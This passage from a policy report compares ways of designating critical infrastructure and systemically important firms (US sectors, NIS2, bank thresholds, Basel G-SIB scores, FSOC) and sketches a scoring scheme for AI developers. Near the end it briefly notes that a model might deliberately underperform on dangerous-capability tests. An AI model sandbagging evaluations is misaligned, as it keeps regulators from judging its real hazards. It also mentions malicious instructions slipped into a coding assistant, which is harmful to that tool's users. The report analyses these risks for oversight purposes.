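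CISA gathers the evidence and consults other agencies and the industry. If the answer to all five questions is yes, the proposal should go forward for official designation. The department described this process as a deliberation that could produce several alternatives, not a formula. Only the third question is about the severity of harm. The last two are about whether a listing would add anything, so an industry that is vital to the country can still fail them.

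The president makes the final decision on the list of sectors. Under PPD-21 the Secretary of Homeland Security could change the sectors after consulting a White House adviser, but under the 2021 law the secretary recommends changes to the president. Because the list is in a presidential directive, a later president can change it without Congress.

The 2021 report recommended evaluating two candidates, space and the bioeconomy (industries based on biological materials and processes), but did not go as far as recommending that the president list them. In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a congressional commission, argued for listing space because adversaries had already attacked space systems and other sectors depended on them. NSM-22 added neither, though the reasons officials gave did not deny that either industry is vital. *The Invisible Backbone*,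 the Americans for Responsible Innovation paper that proposes an AI sector, reports that senior officials said space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made little sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough.

### Election systems in 2017

Officials can also add an industry to an existing sector. On January 6, 2017, two weeks before leaving office, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson made election infrastructure a subsector of the Government Facilities sector. It covered polling places, storage sites, voter registration databases, voting machines and the systems that count and report results. On the same day, US intelligence agencies published their assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election.

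States run American elections, and many state officials had objected to the designation since Johnson first raised the idea in August 2016. They feared that it would lead to federal control. Johnson acknowledged their opposition but went ahead, saying that the designation would not bring federal takeover or regulation and that only officials who asked for help would receive it. The National Association of Secretaries of State, which represents most states' chief election officials, passed a resolution against the designation the month after he made it. Johnson had not needed the association's consent, and the next administration left the designation in place.

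Eight years later, while Homeland Security was reviewing CISA's election work, the same association wrote to praise that work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the association valued services including security assessments of polling places, cybersecurity support and classified briefings. In March 2025 the administration cancelled federal funding for the centre through which election offices shared information about threats. The designation did not impose the obligations the states had worried about, but it did not guarantee the benefits either.

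### Counting assets

A government that lists energy as a critical sector still has to decide which power plants are critical. A 2003 White House strategy therefore directed the Department of Homeland Security to develop a uniform method for identifying nationally critical facilities and to build a database of them. The department began asking states for nominations in 2004 but had no standard procedure for collecting them.

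By 2006 the National Asset Database had grown from 160 entries to 77,069. The department's inspector general found nuclear plants and dams in it, along with petting zoos and water parks. Indiana had 8,591 entries, more than any other state. San Francisco listed its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City listed subway stations individually. The inspector general also found no assurance that the database included the truly critical assets.

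The department had not defined how important an asset had to be for inclusion or what counted as a single asset. States also had a reason to list more assets, because officials used the database to help allocate counterterrorism grants. AI poses a similar counting problem, since a developer could describe a model, its fine-tuned variants and the products built on them as one system or as twenty.

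A very broad database can still be useful if being listed in it has no consequences. Federal agencies keep a separate set of infrastructure maps that includes truck driving schools and cruise ship terminals, because an emergency manager might need to find one.

In 2007, Congress passed a law that kept the database but required a separate, classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic. The power plant in the first section was added to this list because the damage its loss would cause exceeded unpublished cutoffs.

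Security analysts usually assess risk by combining threat (whether anyone wants to attack), vulnerability (how easily an attack would succeed) and consequence. The list uses consequence alone. A very strong dam above a large city can therefore outrank a poorly defended chemical plant that attackers have already probed. This approach is defensible because officials can estimate the damage from a flood much better than the intentions of a terrorist group, and the ranking does not have to change with every intelligence report. However, it directs attention to the places that would be worst to lose, even if attention would do more good elsewhere. GAO reported in 2013 that the department had moved to this approach without validating it or identifying how the change affected users. The department then commissioned an outside review.

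Most of the officials and infrastructure stakeholders GAO interviewed for its 2022 audit doubted the list's value. One reason was that, according to the stakeholders, the list did not reflect cyberattacks, which they named among the most prevalent threats they faced. A nomination describes the loss of a particular asset, which suits a bomb or a flood. But a software flaw can disable a thousand small sites on the same day, none of them important enough to be listed, and a fault in a widely used AI model would spread in the same way.

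GAO conducted interviews in four sectors and six of CISA's ten regions, and cautioned that the results did not represent all sectors. Its finding that at most a quarter of states and territories took part in any recent year is more reliable because it covers the whole country. Some states that did not take part said they lacked the expertise to model the effects of a complex system failing.

### Functions and organisations

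A fire at a rural Michigan gas pumping station in January 2019 shows that a problem at one small site can cause widespread disruption. The Congressional Research Service reports that the fire set off an explosion on the year's coldest day. The governor asked residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the gas distribution system from collapsing, and carmakers temporarily stopped production. The utility's own investigation found that its equipment was properly maintained and that high winds had made a routine venting process dangerous. It seems very unlikely that a state official would have nominated the station as a nationally critical asset.

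CISA tried to deal with such chains of failure by starting from services. In 2019 it published 55 National Critical Functions in four groups: connect (nine functions), distribute (nine), manage (24) and supply (13). Analysts break each function down into systems and then into assets. For "Supply water", the systems include public water systems and the assets include treatment plants.

CISA's definition covers functions whose "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would be debilitating. This is broader than the 2001 statute's "incapacity or destruction" because it includes harm from how a system operates as well as harm from its loss, so it fits frontier AI better.

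Functions are a poor basis for deciding whom to oversee, though, because nobody owns a function such as "supply water", and so a government has nobody to notify, inspect or give orders to. Most of the stakeholders who spoke to GAO were not involved in the framework, did not know about it or were unsure of its goals, and they did not know where their own organisations fell within it. CISA officials replied that the framework was meant for analysing national risks and that local operators were the least likely to know about it.

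Lists of organisations avoid this problem. A 2013 executive order told the Secretary of Homeland Security to identify each year the infrastructure where a cyberattack could cause a regional or national catastrophe. The department notified owners confidentially, and they could ask it to reconsider. The order barred the secretary from listing commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services, so a general-purpose chatbot would have been excluded however many people relied on it.

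NSM-22 extended this approach to systemically important entities. These are organisations that own, operate or control critical infrastructure whose "disruption or malfunction" could cause nationally significant, cascading harm. The list has fewer than 500 names and is not public. The memorandum left CISA and other agencies to decide how to choose the entities.

A presidential memorandum cannot by itself give an agency new power over a private company, so the risk-management requirements that NSM-22 attached to the list depend on whatever authority each sector's regulator already has. The original Cyberspace Solarium Commission had wanted to go further and let the secretary of homeland security designate the most important infrastructure and require certain actions from its owners. The department recommended studying the idea in 2021. The House included a version in its defence bill the following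 year, but negotiators dropped it from the final text.

This category comes closest among the American infrastructure categories to covering a frontier developer, because it applies to organisations and the word "malfunction" could include a model that behaves dangerously. But the developer would still have to control critical infrastructure. That is easier to show for a company with large data centres that hospitals and banks rely on than for a laboratory with an exceptionally dangerous model and few customers.

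### Rules that attach by size

Laws with binding duties tend to use much broader classes, which they define in advance. The main American example, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), will require covered organisations to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

CISA's 2024 proposal would cover all 16 sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*. An organisation in one of them would qualify if it was too large to count as a small business under federal standards, or if it met a special criterion for its sector, such as supplying certain information technology to the federal government. A company could therefore be covered without owning any asset that meets the 2001 definition. CISA argued that attackers are more likely to target large organisations and that attacks on them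 do more damage. It estimated that about 316,000 organisations would qualify, more than 600 times as many as are on the list of systemically important entities.

The rule is not yet in force. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the rule and sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026, where it was still pending on November 10. Many commenters had asked for a narrower scope. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

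The proposal would probably cover large AI developers as ordinary software companies. The small-business limit for a software publisher is about $47 million in annual receipts, so the newcomer in the previous section's worked example, with revenue of $20 million, would be exempt unless it met a special criterion, for example by selling to the government. But the duty to report falls on the organisation that suffers the incident. If a developer's model broke into another company's network, any duty to report would fall on that company rather than the developer.

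The European Union uses both size and individual selection. Its NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law that member states had to put into national law by October 2024, covers most medium-sized and large organisations in 18 listed sectors. An organisation is generally big enough if it has at least 50 staff, or if its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. Some kinds of organisation, such as those that run internet domain registries, are covered at any size. The list includes cloud and data centre providers but not AI developers as such, though a developer that sells access to a hosted model may count as a cloud provider.

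Under the companion Critical Entities Resilience directive, which deals with hazards such as floods and sabotage, each government had until July 17, 2026 to select the critical entities in 11 sectors. It has to consider how many people use the service, how far other sectors depend on it, the organisation's market share, the area a disruption would affect and the available alternatives. A selected organisation then falls under the strictest tier of NIS2 whatever its size. The size rule covers most organisations with little effort, and selection adds the small ones that matter, much as the AI Act supplements its compute threshold with a power to designate models below it.

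In September 2024 the British government declared data centres critical national infrastructure, the first addition since space and defence in 2015. Operators gained a dedicated team in government and priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre but took on no new legal obligations. A bill introduced in November 2025 proposed obligations for data centres with an electrical capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. Officials can check a building's power supply from outside much more easily than they can check how much computation went into a model. Both the designation and the bill apply to data centre operators, so they affect a developer that rents its computers only through the operator.

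| Rule | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (proposed rule) | Organisations in 16 sectors above the small-business limit, plus some smaller ones | Report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 |
| NIS2 | Medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, plus some smaller ones | Manage cyber risks; give a first warning of serious incidents within 24 hours |
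| Critical Entities Resilience directive | Organisations that a national government names | Assess risks and take measures to stay in operation |
| UK critical national infrastructure label | Data centres | None |

### The proposal for an AI sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to list AI as a critical infrastructure sector through a new national security memorandum. The sector would cover model developers, the data centres that run the models, makers of specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. It would also include outside infrastructure built for AI, such as the fibre links between AI data centres. The group's paper condenses CISA's five questions into four and concludes that AI qualifies.

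The hardest question for the proposal is whether AI forms a logical collection. Officials decided against making space a sector because it was already part of so many others, and the paper shows at length that AI is part of government, defence, finance and energy, which strengthens the comparison with space. Most of the proposed members also already belong to the Information Technology sector, which includes hardware manufacturers, software developers and service providers. The paper responds that other agencies regulated the core functions of space systems, while no comparable authority covers AI. This answers the question about gaps in existing oversight well, but it does not make AI a more coherent category.

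The evidence is mixed on whether disruption would be debilitating. The paper cites a 2024 survey in which 64 percent of federal employees said they used AI at least several times a week. That doesn't show they depended on it, since many could have managed without it for a while, although reliance has grown since. The paper is more persuasive about concentration. A few companies make the models that other products run on, so one failure could affect many services at once. The paper also reports that Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, which shows that an enemy already sees such buildings as targets.

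Several of its other examples involve harm of a different kind. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped them from running. The paper also warns about the theft of a model's weights (its parameters), which leaves the owner with a working model and goes unnoticed by customers. Such a theft is dangerous, but it involves neither incapacity nor destruction, so the 2001 definition fits AI data centres better than models.

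CISA's last question is whether the industry needs a partnership it does not already have. The paper's version is easier to pass because it only requires that the sector would benefit from coordination. Experience suggests that listing and cooperation are loosely connected. According to the Congressional Research Service, the food and agriculture sector's information-sharing centre closed in 2008 for lack of active users, even though the sector was listed. Space companies founded a centre in 2019 without being listed. A 2013 study found that cooperation was strongest in industries that had a strong trade association and faced specific threats to individual companies. The leading AI developers fit that description fairly well, but they already share threat information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

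#### What a listing would bring

If AI were designated a critical infrastructure sector, it would get a lead agency, councils, intelligence assessments of threats to AI, and a place in the national risk management plan. The government could also designate the most important AI companies as systemically important entities. According to the paper, the lead agency would also coordinate financing, faster permits and emergency powers over supply chains, so developers might well welcome the sector designation.

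However, the risk plan and the list of systemically important entities both come from NSM-22, the memorandum under review. The councils' status is also unsettled. From 2006 they met under a legal framework that exempted some of their discussions from the usual open-meeting rules, so that companies could talk frankly about their weaknesses. Homeland Security ended the framework in March 2025, along with advisory bodies that included its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. The decision drew a backlash from experts and infrastructure operators, according to *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026). In July 2026 the department proposed a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience, or ANCHOR-CI. CISA was still setting it up in September, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical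 vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

CISA also has less to offer than it once did. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut the agency's staff by about 30 percent and the budget of its risk analysis centre from $134 million to $36 million. The hiring that Geller reported may restore some capacity, but a new sector would compete with 16 others for it.

The paper calls for an AI-specific lead agency but does not name one, and choosing it could start a dispute between agencies over authority. CISA already leads the Information Technology sector, the Commerce Department houses the government's centre for testing AI models, and the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409. If the president chose one of the three, the other two would keep their existing powers, and developers would still have to deal with all of them.

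#### What it would not bring

A listing would not require a developer to test a model before release, limit access to it or shut it down. The label does little by itself. Pipelines, for example, belonged to a listed sector for years, but the Transportation Security Administration relied on voluntary standards even though it had the legal power to regulate them. It used that power to issue binding orders only after the attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021. No federal agency has a comparable general power over the safety of AI models. The paper addresses part of this problem by separately asking Congress for enforceable security standards for data centres and the rest of the AI industry. Those standards would protect AI systems from attackers but would do little for people harmed by a working model.

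Listing AI as a sector would also fail to single out frontier developers, since the sector would include chip designers and companies reselling old models as well as the largest laboratories. Under the paper's proposal, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would instead classify systems by how advanced they are, how people use them and how much harm they could do. The government could begin that work without creating a sector. If it also wanted the councils and services that come with one, it could make AI a subsector of Information Technology, much as Johnson made elections a subsector of an existing sector. It would then not have to define a boundary around everything that AI touches.

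## How banks and other financial firms are measured for systemic importance

Financial regulators publish most of the numbers they use to identify systemically important firms, whereas infrastructure officials keep the cutoffs for their main lists secret. Regulators test American banks by total assets and also score the world's largest banks on 13 measurements. For other American financial companies, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designed a short numerical screen followed by a much longer investigation.

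### The size line for American banks

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for every bank holding company (a company that owns one or more banks) with at least $50 billion in total assets. The standards cover capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (cash and easily sold assets that a bank keeps to repay depositors). In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion if it saw sufficient reason.

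Regional banks pushed hardest for the change, arguing that a lender that took deposits and made ordinary loans had little in common with a Wall Street trading firm. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked a Senate committee in 2015 to raise the $50 billion threshold, which his own bank was approaching. Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor who led its work on bank supervision, had suggested in 2014 that the threshold was too low. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Act is named after, agreed, though by 2018 he sat on the board of Signature Bank, which stood to benefit. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other opponents replied that banks in the exempted range had needed government money in the 2008 crisis.

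In 2019 the Federal Reserve and the other bank regulators sorted banks with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories, with the strictest rules in Category I. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise part of the system, sets out the boundaries between the categories.

| Category | Which banks belong |
|---|---|
| I | US global systemically important banks |
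| II | At least $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity |
| III | At least $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure |
| IV | All others with at least $100 billion in assets |

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and was in Category IV.

#### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

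Most of Silicon Valley Bank's customers were technology companies, and most of the money they deposited was above the $250,000 limit on government insurance. The bank had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The government then guaranteed all the deposits, using an emergency power meant for failures that threaten the wider financial system, even though it had treated the bank as too small for the toughest rules.

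The Federal Reserve reviewed its own conduct and published the results in April 2023. It found that Silicon Valley Bank's managers had failed to manage their risks, and that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When supervisors did find problems, they did too little to make the bank fix them (Federal Reserve, 2023). Michael Barr, who led the review, also blamed "a shift in the stance of supervisory policy" that had reduced standards, quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*.

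The higher threshold had left the bank with lower capital and liquidity requirements. The review concluded that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient (reproduced in regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

Critics accepted that supervision had failed but disputed that the size threshold was to blame. *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley*, published by the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argued that the Federal Reserve should have blamed inflation and its own interest rate increases rather than the 2018 reform. The objection has considerable merit, because examiners had found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank and the 2018 law left the Federal Reserve free to impose tougher standards on a bank of that size.

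But the effects of the threshold are hard to separate from the effects of supervision. KQED reported that the review blamed both the 2019 exemptions and a cultural shift toward less assertive oversight. Supervisors have limited time and spend less of it on banks that the rules treat as less important. AI testers would probably also spend less time on models below a compute threshold.

The failure also showed a limit of any size threshold. Total assets do not measure whether a bank's depositors are mostly uninsured and likely to withdraw their money at the same time. A lower threshold would have put Silicon Valley Bank under stricter rules because of its size, but it would not have identified this weakness.

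#### Raising the line again

The Federal Reserve is planning to raise the size thresholds at which banks face tougher standards, according to Berry (2026) in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. In June, Walker (2026) estimated in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* that an update could ease requirements for six banks. American Express and Deutsche Bank's American business would be among the biggest beneficiaries.

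Officials and legislators also want the thresholds to adjust automatically. Williams (2026) reported in *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* that Senator Katie Britt planned a bill to index bank thresholds. By December, the Federal Reserve was considering adjusting its own fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

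As prices rise, a fixed dollar threshold gradually covers banks that have become no more important. Indexing the threshold to inflation or economic growth can prevent this because economists broadly agree on how to measure both. There is no equally settled measure of how the danger from a given amount of training compute changes from year to year.

### The score for global banks

The Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and bank supervisors, scores the largest banks every year. A bank that scores above a cutoff becomes a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) and has to hold more capital.

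The sample in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* includes the 75 largest banks by total exposures (a broad measure of what a bank owns and has promised to pay), the previous year's G-SIBs, and any banks that national supervisors add. A bank and its subsidiaries count as one group, so moving business between subsidiaries does not lower the group's score.

Each of the 13 indicators has the same basic formula:

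Indicator score = (the bank's amount ÷ the total for the whole sample) × 10,000

The result is in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A bank with 3 percent of the sample's total exposures gets 300 points for that indicator. The committee averages the indicators within each of five categories, then averages the five category scores, so each category counts for 20 percent of the final score.

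#### One bank's score

A hypothetical bank with total exposures of €2.24 trillion would have 2 percent of the sample's total and score 200 for size. The sample's total was about €112 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. The other shares in this table are also hypothetical.

| Category | The bank's share of each sample total | Category score |
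|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures 2% | 200 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on foreigners 2%; liabilities to foreigners 1% | 150 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms 1%; liabilities to them 2%; securities issued 1.5% | 150 |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients 15%; payments 9%; underwriting of new shares and bonds 3%; trading volume 3% | 900, capped at 500 |
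| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives 1%; assets without a reliable market price 1%; securities held for trading or sale 1% | 100 |

Substitutability is the only category with unequal weights. Custody and payments each count for a third, and underwriting and trading volume each count for a sixth. The bank's uncapped substitutability score is therefore (1,500 + 900) ÷ 3 + (300 + 300) ÷ 6 = 900. The cap lowers this to 500, so the bank's overall score is (200 + 150 + 150 + 500 + 100) ÷ 5 = 220.

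The cutoff is 130, so this bank is a G-SIB. The committee then sorts G-SIBs into buckets, and each bucket adds a surcharge to the bank's capital requirement, which is a percentage of its risk-weighted assets.

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% |

The invented bank falls in bucket 1. Without the cap, it would have scored 300 and fallen in bucket 2. The committee adopted the cap after finding in 2013 that substitutability had a larger effect than intended on the scores of banks dominant in custody, payments and underwriting. The cap made the scores more balanced, but once a bank reaches it, the bank can take over more of the world's payments and become harder to replace without its substitutability score rising.

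The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, published the latest list of global systemically important banks on November 25, 2026. It has the same 29 banks as the year before, according to the Chinese business news report *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (第一财经, 2026). JPMorgan Chase is the only bank in bucket 4. Bucket 5 is empty, and the larger increase in required capital for entering it gives JPMorgan a reason to stay out. *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026) reports that BNP Paribas moved up to bucket 3, which raises its capital surcharge to 2 percent, and that the Japanese bank MUFG moved down to bucket 1.

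#### Judgement and the likelihood of failure

Supervisors can override the formula, for example by adding a bank that scores below 130. The Basel Committee expects them to do so rarely and to document their evidence. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to ask for a lower capital requirement than for a higher one, and the reverse is true for supervisors in other countries. This makes it harder for governments to favour their own banks or disadvantage foreign ones.

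Neither the formula nor the supervisors' adjustments account for how likely a bank is to fail, so a cautious bank and a reckless one with the same business get the same score. That is sensible for setting a capital surcharge, which is meant to make failure less likely at the banks whose failure would do the most harm. But it means the list doesn't show which banks are most likely to fail. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, had about 0.2 percent of the sample's total exposures in 2022. That would have given it about 20 points for size, and its overall score would have been far below the cutoff.

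#### Relative and fixed scores

A bank's score depends partly on what other banks do. If its rivals grow and it does not, its share of the total falls, and so does its score. Even a correction to one bank's data changes every other bank's score.

Before the cap, all the scores add up to 10,000. The sample for the end of 2024 had 79 banks, so the average score was about 127, just below the cutoff of 130. Unless the banks were all nearly the same size, some would score above the cutoff even if the banking system had become much safer. The scores also don't reflect changes that affect every bank equally. If all the banks doubled their holdings of risky derivatives, every score would stay the same.

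The United States therefore calculates a second score for its own G-SIBs. This score replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term wholesale funding, which is money from large lenders who can withdraw it quickly. For the other four categories, it multiplies the bank's dollar amounts by fixed numbers instead of dividing them by a global total. A bank can therefore calculate exactly how much a planned change would reduce its score, regardless of what other banks do. Each of the two scores corresponds to a surcharge, and the higher surcharge applies.

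Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the fixed scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18 percent in total, while their relative scores fell by 3 percent. The Federal Reserve thinks part of the increase reflects economic growth rather than greater risk. In March 2026 it proposed dividing most of the fixed numbers by 1.2 and then adjusting them every year for economic growth and inflation. It also proposed averaging some measurements over the year, so that banks gain less by shrinking them briefly in December. It was preparing to finalise a new surcharge rule at the start of December, according to EconoTimes.

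According to the proposal, systemic risk is "inherently a relative concept". This is persuasive for harm from loss. When a bank's competitors grow, its customers have more places to go if it fails, and the economy can absorb its losses more easily. The argument does not apply to harm from operation, because a model that can break into a hospital's computers is no less dangerous when a rival's model can do it too.

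### The screen for nonbank companies

Insurers, lenders and investment firms differ too much for one size threshold to suit them all, so Congress let FSOC choose which firms to designate. The requirement that at least 85 percent of a company's revenue or assets be financial matters most for conglomerates. General Electric, which made jet engines and power turbines, did not qualify as a financial company, but its lending subsidiary, GE Capital, did. A similar test for AI would exclude Google, which gets most of its revenue from advertising, unless the law allowed regulators to designate its AI division separately.

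The Dodd-Frank Act requires FSOC to weigh factors including a company's ties to other large financial firms and its importance as a source of credit, including to low-income communities. FSOC must also consider whether the company owns its assets or manages them for clients, because clients bear the losses on assets that a firm only manages. It can add any other factor it considers appropriate. The Act sets no weights or cutoffs.

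In 2012 FSOC grouped these factors under six headings. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability indicate how much harm a company's failure would do. Leverage (how much of its business depends on borrowed money), liquidity and existing supervision indicate how vulnerable the company is. FSOC therefore considered both harm and vulnerability, while the Basel score covers only harm.

#### The three stages

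Stage 1 was a numerical screen. A company went on to the next stage if it had at least $50 billion in total assets and also met at least one of these tests:

- $30 billion in outstanding credit default swaps on the company, which are contracts that pay out if it defaults
- $3.5 billion in derivative liabilities
- $20 billion in debt
- Assets at least 15 times its equity
- Debt due within a year equal to at least 10 percent of its assets

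A finance company with $60 billion in assets, $6 billion in equity and $25 billion in debt would have passed the screen because of its debt, even though its assets were only ten times its equity. With $49 billion in assets, it would normally have dropped out, even if much of its debt was due the next day. FSOC kept the right to look at such a company anyway.

In Stage 2, staff studied existing data, and in Stage 3 they studied the company's own records. Neither stage had numerical cutoffs, so staff had to judge how far the company's distress would spread to its creditors, its customers and the markets where it sold assets. FSOC kept the companies' names confidential until it reached a final decision.

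A designation needs two-thirds of FSOC's voting members, which is seven votes when all ten seats are filled, and the Treasury Secretary, who chairs FSOC, can block it alone. FSOC dropped the Stage 1 numerical thresholds when it rewrote its guidance in 2019, but it cannot change the voting rule, which is set by statute.

#### The four companies

FSOC designated four companies, all because of what would happen if they got into financial distress.

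| Company | Designated | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| AIG, an insurer | July 2013 | Many large financial firms would have taken losses, and customers could have cashed in life insurance policies, forcing it to sell assets quickly |
| GE Capital, a lender | July 2013 | It borrowed heavily through short-term debt held by money market funds, and it was a major lender to businesses |
| Prudential Financial, a life insurer | September 2013 | Derivatives and borrowing tied it to large banks, and mass withdrawals by policyholders could have forced asset sales |
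| MetLife, a life insurer | December 2014 | It posed similar risks to Prudential, and also raised money by lending out securities, which it might have had to repay at short notice |

AIG was an easy choice for designation because the government had rescued it in 2008. The case for GE Capital was also fairly concrete. It was a major borrower from money market funds, which promise investors that they can withdraw their money at any time, so its default could start a run on the funds. The cases for designating Prudential and MetLife depended more on assumptions about how policyholders would behave in a crisis, and a court later overturned MetLife's designation.

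Three of the four firms that FSOC designated were insurers, although investment banks had been at the centre of the financial crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service, this helped the insurance industry argue that FSOC was trying to bring federal regulation into a business that Congress had left to the states. FSOC also considered asset managers, but their industry and reportedly the Securities and Exchange Commission resisted, and FSOC designated none.

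The Federal Reserve supervised the four designated companies but never completed the full set of special standards that justified designating them. It proposed some, but had trouble adapting rules written for banks to companies with a different business. A legislature that creates a class of frontier AI developers could repeat this mistake by spending years deciding who belongs in it and leaving their duties until later.

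#### The eight utilities

FSOC's other designation power has been much less controversial. In 2012 FSOC designated eight financial market utilities, the systems that firms use to pay each other and complete trades. One of them, the Options Clearing Corporation, stands between the buyers and sellers of options, so traders do not have to worry about whether the other side can pay.

FSOC chose these utilities by considering the value of the transactions each one handles, the losses its users could suffer, its links to similar systems and the effect of its failure on financial stability. The list has not changed since. Designation did not change which regulator oversees each utility, but it gave the utilities access to accounts and emergency loans at the Federal Reserve. The rules for designated utilities concern risk management and resemble those they already followed.

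The utilities were also easier to identify. A clearing system is critical because of what it does, and its users can confirm that they have no alternative. FSOC could show that a life insurer was critical only by predicting a chain of events that had never happened.

### An illustrative score for AI developers

An AI regulator could copy the Basel formula. The score below is the author's illustration, and all the figures are invented. It compares ten developers and gives equal weight to each one's share of five totals:

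1. The compute used to train its best model
2. Monthly users
3. Businesses whose products depend on its models
4. Customers who could not switch to a rival within a week
5. Dangerous tasks that its best model can complete, out of a secret set of 100, such as breaking into a test network

The average score among ten developers is always 1,000, so suppose the regulator uses that as its cutoff. Three of the developers are the large lab, the newcomer and the fine-tuner from the earlier example, whose models are all very good at hacking. A fourth runs a popular chatbot on a weak model.

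| Developer | Compute | Users | Dependent businesses | Hard to replace | Dangerous tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | 3,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| Popular chatbot | 200 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 250 | 1,490 |
| Fine-tuner | 20 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 2,000 | 484 |
| Newcomer | 72 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 2,000 | 454 |

The large lab, the fine-tuner and the newcomer each have a model that completes 80 of the dangerous tasks. The chatbot's model completes 10, and the models of the six developers not shown complete 25 each. The total is 400, so a developer whose model completes 80 tasks has a 20 percent share, or 2,000 points.

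The score is a reasonable measure of the harm from losing a company. If the large lab or the chatbot company shut down, many people and businesses would lose a service they rely on, and both companies are above the cutoff. But the fine-tuner and the newcomer are far below it, even though their models are just as good at hacking as the large lab's. The number of users, the number of dependent businesses and the difficulty of replacement tend to rise together, and they make up 60 percent of the score.

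#### Changing the weights

The obvious fix is to give dangerous tasks more weight. If they count for 60 percent and the other four measures for 10 percent each, the newcomer's score rises to 1,227 and the fine-tuner's to 1,242, so both join the class. The chatbot company's score drops to 870, so it leaves the class. For a regulator worried mainly about hacking, this result looks much better.

Suppose the six other developers catch up and their models also complete 80 tasks each. The total rises from 400 to 730, and the newcomer's share falls from 20 percent to 11 percent. The newcomer's score drops to 685 and the fine-tuner's to 700. Nine developers, rather than three, now have a model that is good at hacking, but two of the original three have left the class even though they are no safer than before.

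A relative score also ranks some developer highest even when none is dangerous. If every model lost nine-tenths of its dangerous abilities, each developer's share would stay the same, and the regulator would designate the same developers.

#### An absolute line for hazards

A regulator could instead designate any developer whose model completes at least 50 of the tasks. This would include the newcomer and the fine-tuner from the start, and the six other developers once their models reached 50. If no model reached 50, no developer would be designated, which is the correct result if the threshold is set correctly. The regulator could still use a relative score that excludes the dangerous tasks to decide which developers need backup plans because so many others depend on them.

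Hacking and biological weapons would need separate thresholds, because a model that was excellent at one and useless at the other might have an average score that looks harmless. The thresholds would also need revising, since a task that is dangerous today may matter little once defenders have fixed the flaws it exploits. But the regulator would compare models with the defences against them, rather than with each other.

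Choosing the number would be the hardest part. Bank regulators can study how past bank failures affected creditors, but AI regulators have far fewer incidents to learn from, and completing 50 test tasks does not translate directly into an amount of harm. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the tests, or a model might underperform without being trained to. A test only works if the regulator knows the model exists. If a developer used a powerful model only internally, there would be no outside users to attract attention, so the regulator would need another way to find the model, such as a duty to report large training runs.

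## Regulating the firm, the activity or the supplier others depend on

Before regulators can measure importance, they must decide whether to assess a company, an activity many companies carry out, or a service many companies buy. Entity-based regulation applies to a named company, while activities-based regulation applies to anyone who does a certain thing, such as running a money market fund. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) changed which of these two approaches it preferred in 2019 and again in 2023, and in March 2026 it proposed to switch back. There is a similar dispute in AI policy over whether to regulate the developer, the model or the way people use it. European financial regulators have begun to oversee technology suppliers that many banks depend on, and these could come to include AI developers.

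### FSOC's changes of direction

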